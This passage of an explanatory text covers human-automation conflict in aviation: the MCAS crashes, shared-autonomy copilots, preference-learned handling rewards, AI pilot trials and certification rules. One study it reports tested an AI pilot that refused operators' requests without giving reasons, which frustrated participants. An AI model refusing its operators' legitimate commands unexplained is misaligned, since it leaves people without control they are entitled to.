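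Each of the captain's corrections was evidence that MCAS was doing the wrong thing, but the software had no rule for using that evidence. Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either, although it had stopped automatic nose-down adjustments on earlier 737s. The human and machine strategies did not match, because each time the crew cancelled the movement as an error, MCAS started a new cycle.

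The official findings also describe other faults. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Bellamy (2019) reported that it contained 89 findings and did not attribute the crash to a single cause.

| Type of fault | Finding |
|---|---|
| Strategy | MCAS activated repeatedly against the crew's corrections |
| Sensor | The angle-of-attack sensor was misaligned |
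| Design | MCAS relied on one sensor |
| Training | Neither the flight manual nor crew training mentioned MCAS |
| Safety assessment | The assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong |

The last fault concerned a prediction of human behaviour. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) noted that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without clearly directing them to consider what happens when several alerts go off at once.

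The designers of Auto GCAS had pilots fly the manoeuvre and measured when they acted. Similarly, measuring how crews responded to repeated MCAS activations, with the accompanying alarms, would have tested the three-second assumption before the crashes.

A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in March 2019 after MCAS again responded to a false reading, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's final report blamed a defective sensor, but the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before the crash, so the training fault was not the same as in the first accident. FlightGlobal reported that the NTSB disputed the suggestion that the crew could not have recovered the aircraft.

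The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in 2020 compares two sensors to address faulty readings. Two other changes address cases where the crew and the software act against each other. MCAS now acts only once each time the sensors show a high angle of attack, and it cannot push the nose down harder than the crew can counteract by pulling on the column.

### Choosing the action closest to the pilot's

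A learning system could treat the pilot's commands as information about what the pilot wants. Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed a way to do this in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their software "copilot" learns to estimate the value of each action from the state of the aircraft and the pilot's latest command. It then rules out low-value actions and carries out the remaining action closest to the command.

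An action *a* stays available if

Q(*a*) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − τ) × (Q(best) − Q(worst))

The tolerance τ ranges from 0 to 1. At τ = 0, the copilot always takes the action that has the highest estimated value, and at τ = 1 it always follows the pilot's input.

Suppose a lander is falling fast and the pilot pushes it left with the main engine off. The copilot gives the six possible actions these values:

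| | Push left | No push | Push right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main engine on | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Main engine off | 2 | 0 | 1 |

With τ = 0.2, an action needs a value of at least 8, so the copilot fires the main engine and ignores the push. With τ = 0.4, the threshold is 6. Three actions qualify, and the copilot chooses the one closest to the command, which is to fire the main engine while pushing left. With τ = 0.8, the threshold is 2 and the pilot's command goes through. The middle setting slows the fall and still takes the lander where the pilot wants to go.

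The researchers tested this with 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot could learn to avoid crashing, but it could not see the flags, so it had to infer the landing site from the player's commands. People landed successfully more often and crashed less with the copilot than alone. In a smaller test, the copilot also helped four people land a real drone on a pad while pointing its camera at an object that only they knew about.

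Both tasks suit the method because the person knows the goal and the machine is better at flying. A disoriented pilot's commands are a poor guide to what the pilot wants, so software could infer the wrong goal from them. The method also depends on accurate sensors. A copilot with a false angle-of-attack reading could assign a low value to pulling up and rule it out when the pilot needed to do it.

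### Learning aircraft handling from comparisons

The copilot learned from a reward for landing, but a reward for handling an aircraft well is harder to write. Instructors can often see that one approach was smoother than another even if they can't give a formula for smoothness.

Bewley, Lawry and Richards applied preference learning to this problem in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). A judge compares pairs of simulated fast-jet flights, and software learns a reward from the judge's choices, as in the backflip experiment described earlier.

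The reward is a tree of yes-or-no questions instead of a neural network. For a jet following another aircraft, the first question in a simple tree might be whether the gap is more than 100 metres, and the second whether the two aircraft are banked at similar angles. Each step of a flight gets the score at the end of its route through the tree, and the flight's total is the sum of these scores. For example, a step might score 1 if the gap is good and the bank angles match, 0.4 if only the gap is good, and 0 otherwise. A flight with 70 steps of the first kind, 20 of the second and 10 of the third would then score 78. An instructor who disagrees with the 78 can see which question caused the problem.

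In the reported experiments, the trees performed about as well as neural networks. However, a program with a known scoring rule, rather than pilots, made the comparisons. The results therefore show that the method can recover a consistent rule, but not that it can capture a pilot's judgement, which may be inconsistent or depend on factors the tree does not include.

### Working beside an AI pilot

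A person on board may also have a job other than flying. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied this in *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance*, using a simulated aircraft cabin where participants had to survey ships at sea while an AI pilot flew. They analysed data from 27 people, 22 of whom had never flown an aircraft and only one of whom had a licence, so the results are weak evidence of how professional pilots would respond.

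Each person worked with four versions of the AI pilot, once with ten slow ships and once with 20 faster ones:

- The basic version flew a search pattern, and went wherever the person clicked.
- The "collaborative" version treated a click as a request, which it could refuse without giving a reason.
- The collision-avoidance version went where the person clicked but steered around the ships' weapons range.
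- The search-optimisation version suggested new search patterns for the person to accept or reject.

The AI pilot used conventional controllers and did not learn. Its collision avoidance resembled shared autonomy, because it looked for the safe command closest to the one that would take the aircraft straight to the person's chosen point. To decide what was safe, it used a control barrier function:

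*h* = *d*² − *r*²

where *d* is the distance to a ship and *r* is its weapons range. The rule lets *h* fall quickly when the aircraft is far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the edge of the range.

For example, suppose *r* is 5 kilometres and *h* may fall by at most 5% of its current value per second. At 10 kilometres, the aircraft may approach the ship at up to 188 metres per second, so an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second can head straight for it. At 6 kilometres, the same aircraft has to turn until it is approaching the ship at no more than 46 metres per second. At 5 kilometres, it cannot get any closer.

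People found the collaborative version clearly the most frustrating, and said afterwards that this was mainly because they couldn't tell why it had refused a request. Many praised the collision-avoidance version, which also changed their commands but showed its planned path on the screen. Because the collaborative version refused requests without explaining why, the study cannot show how much an explanation alone would have helped.

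People rated their own performance highest with the collaborative version and lowest with the basic one, so frustration did not go with a lower opinion of the results. Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret their findings as support for the prediction that unexplained refusals would reduce perceived performance, but the averages they report point the other way. They found no clear relationship between people's trust in the AI pilot and how well the mission went.

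The number of ships had a clearer effect. People answered a question about the situation correctly 79% of the time with 10 ships and 61% with 20, and their frustration rose by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

### AI pilots in real aircraft

The best-known AI pilot flies the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can control it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced in April 2024 that the aircraft had flown mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI but did not need to during the dogfights.

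In June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab announced that an AI system from the company Helsing had flown a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, with a safety pilot on board. On one flight, the opponent was a real aircraft.

In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* relayed a report that Air Force test pilots had used AI on the X-62A to evade a simulated missile. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares the project, called Have Remy, to Auto GCAS. Both could act when a pilot is too slow or too busy. Engineers can calculate the last safe moment for a pull-up because the ground is fixed and mapped. The right moment to evade a missile is harder to calculate, or to measure from pilots' own choices, because the missile changes course in response to the aircraft.

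Pilots' judgements affect these systems mostly between flights. DARPA reported that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the X-62A's software over 21 test flights. A safety pilot's decision to disconnect the AI improves later flights only if the engineers act on it, as with other takeovers.

### What regulators require

The X-62A is an experimental military aircraft, so civil rules do not apply to it. For airliners, regulators expect a failure that could destroy the aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot demonstrate this, because even with no failures, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of flying, or 340,000 years, to be 95% confident of meeting the standard.

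Manufacturers therefore must also show that their design process prevents errors, usually by tracing each piece of software back to a written requirement. Such tracing is difficult with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training data and no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, show that the training data cover those conditions, and test whether the system performs as well on data it was not trained on. The paper also sets objectives for explaining the system's output to its users. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

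The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" systems, which stop changing before they enter service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. EASA's concept paper covers only the first kind. A copilot that kept adapting to its pilot during flights would fall outside the paper's scope, because it would no longer be the version the regulator had assessed. Its developer could instead record the pilot's corrections in flight, retrain the copilot on the ground and submit the new version for approval.
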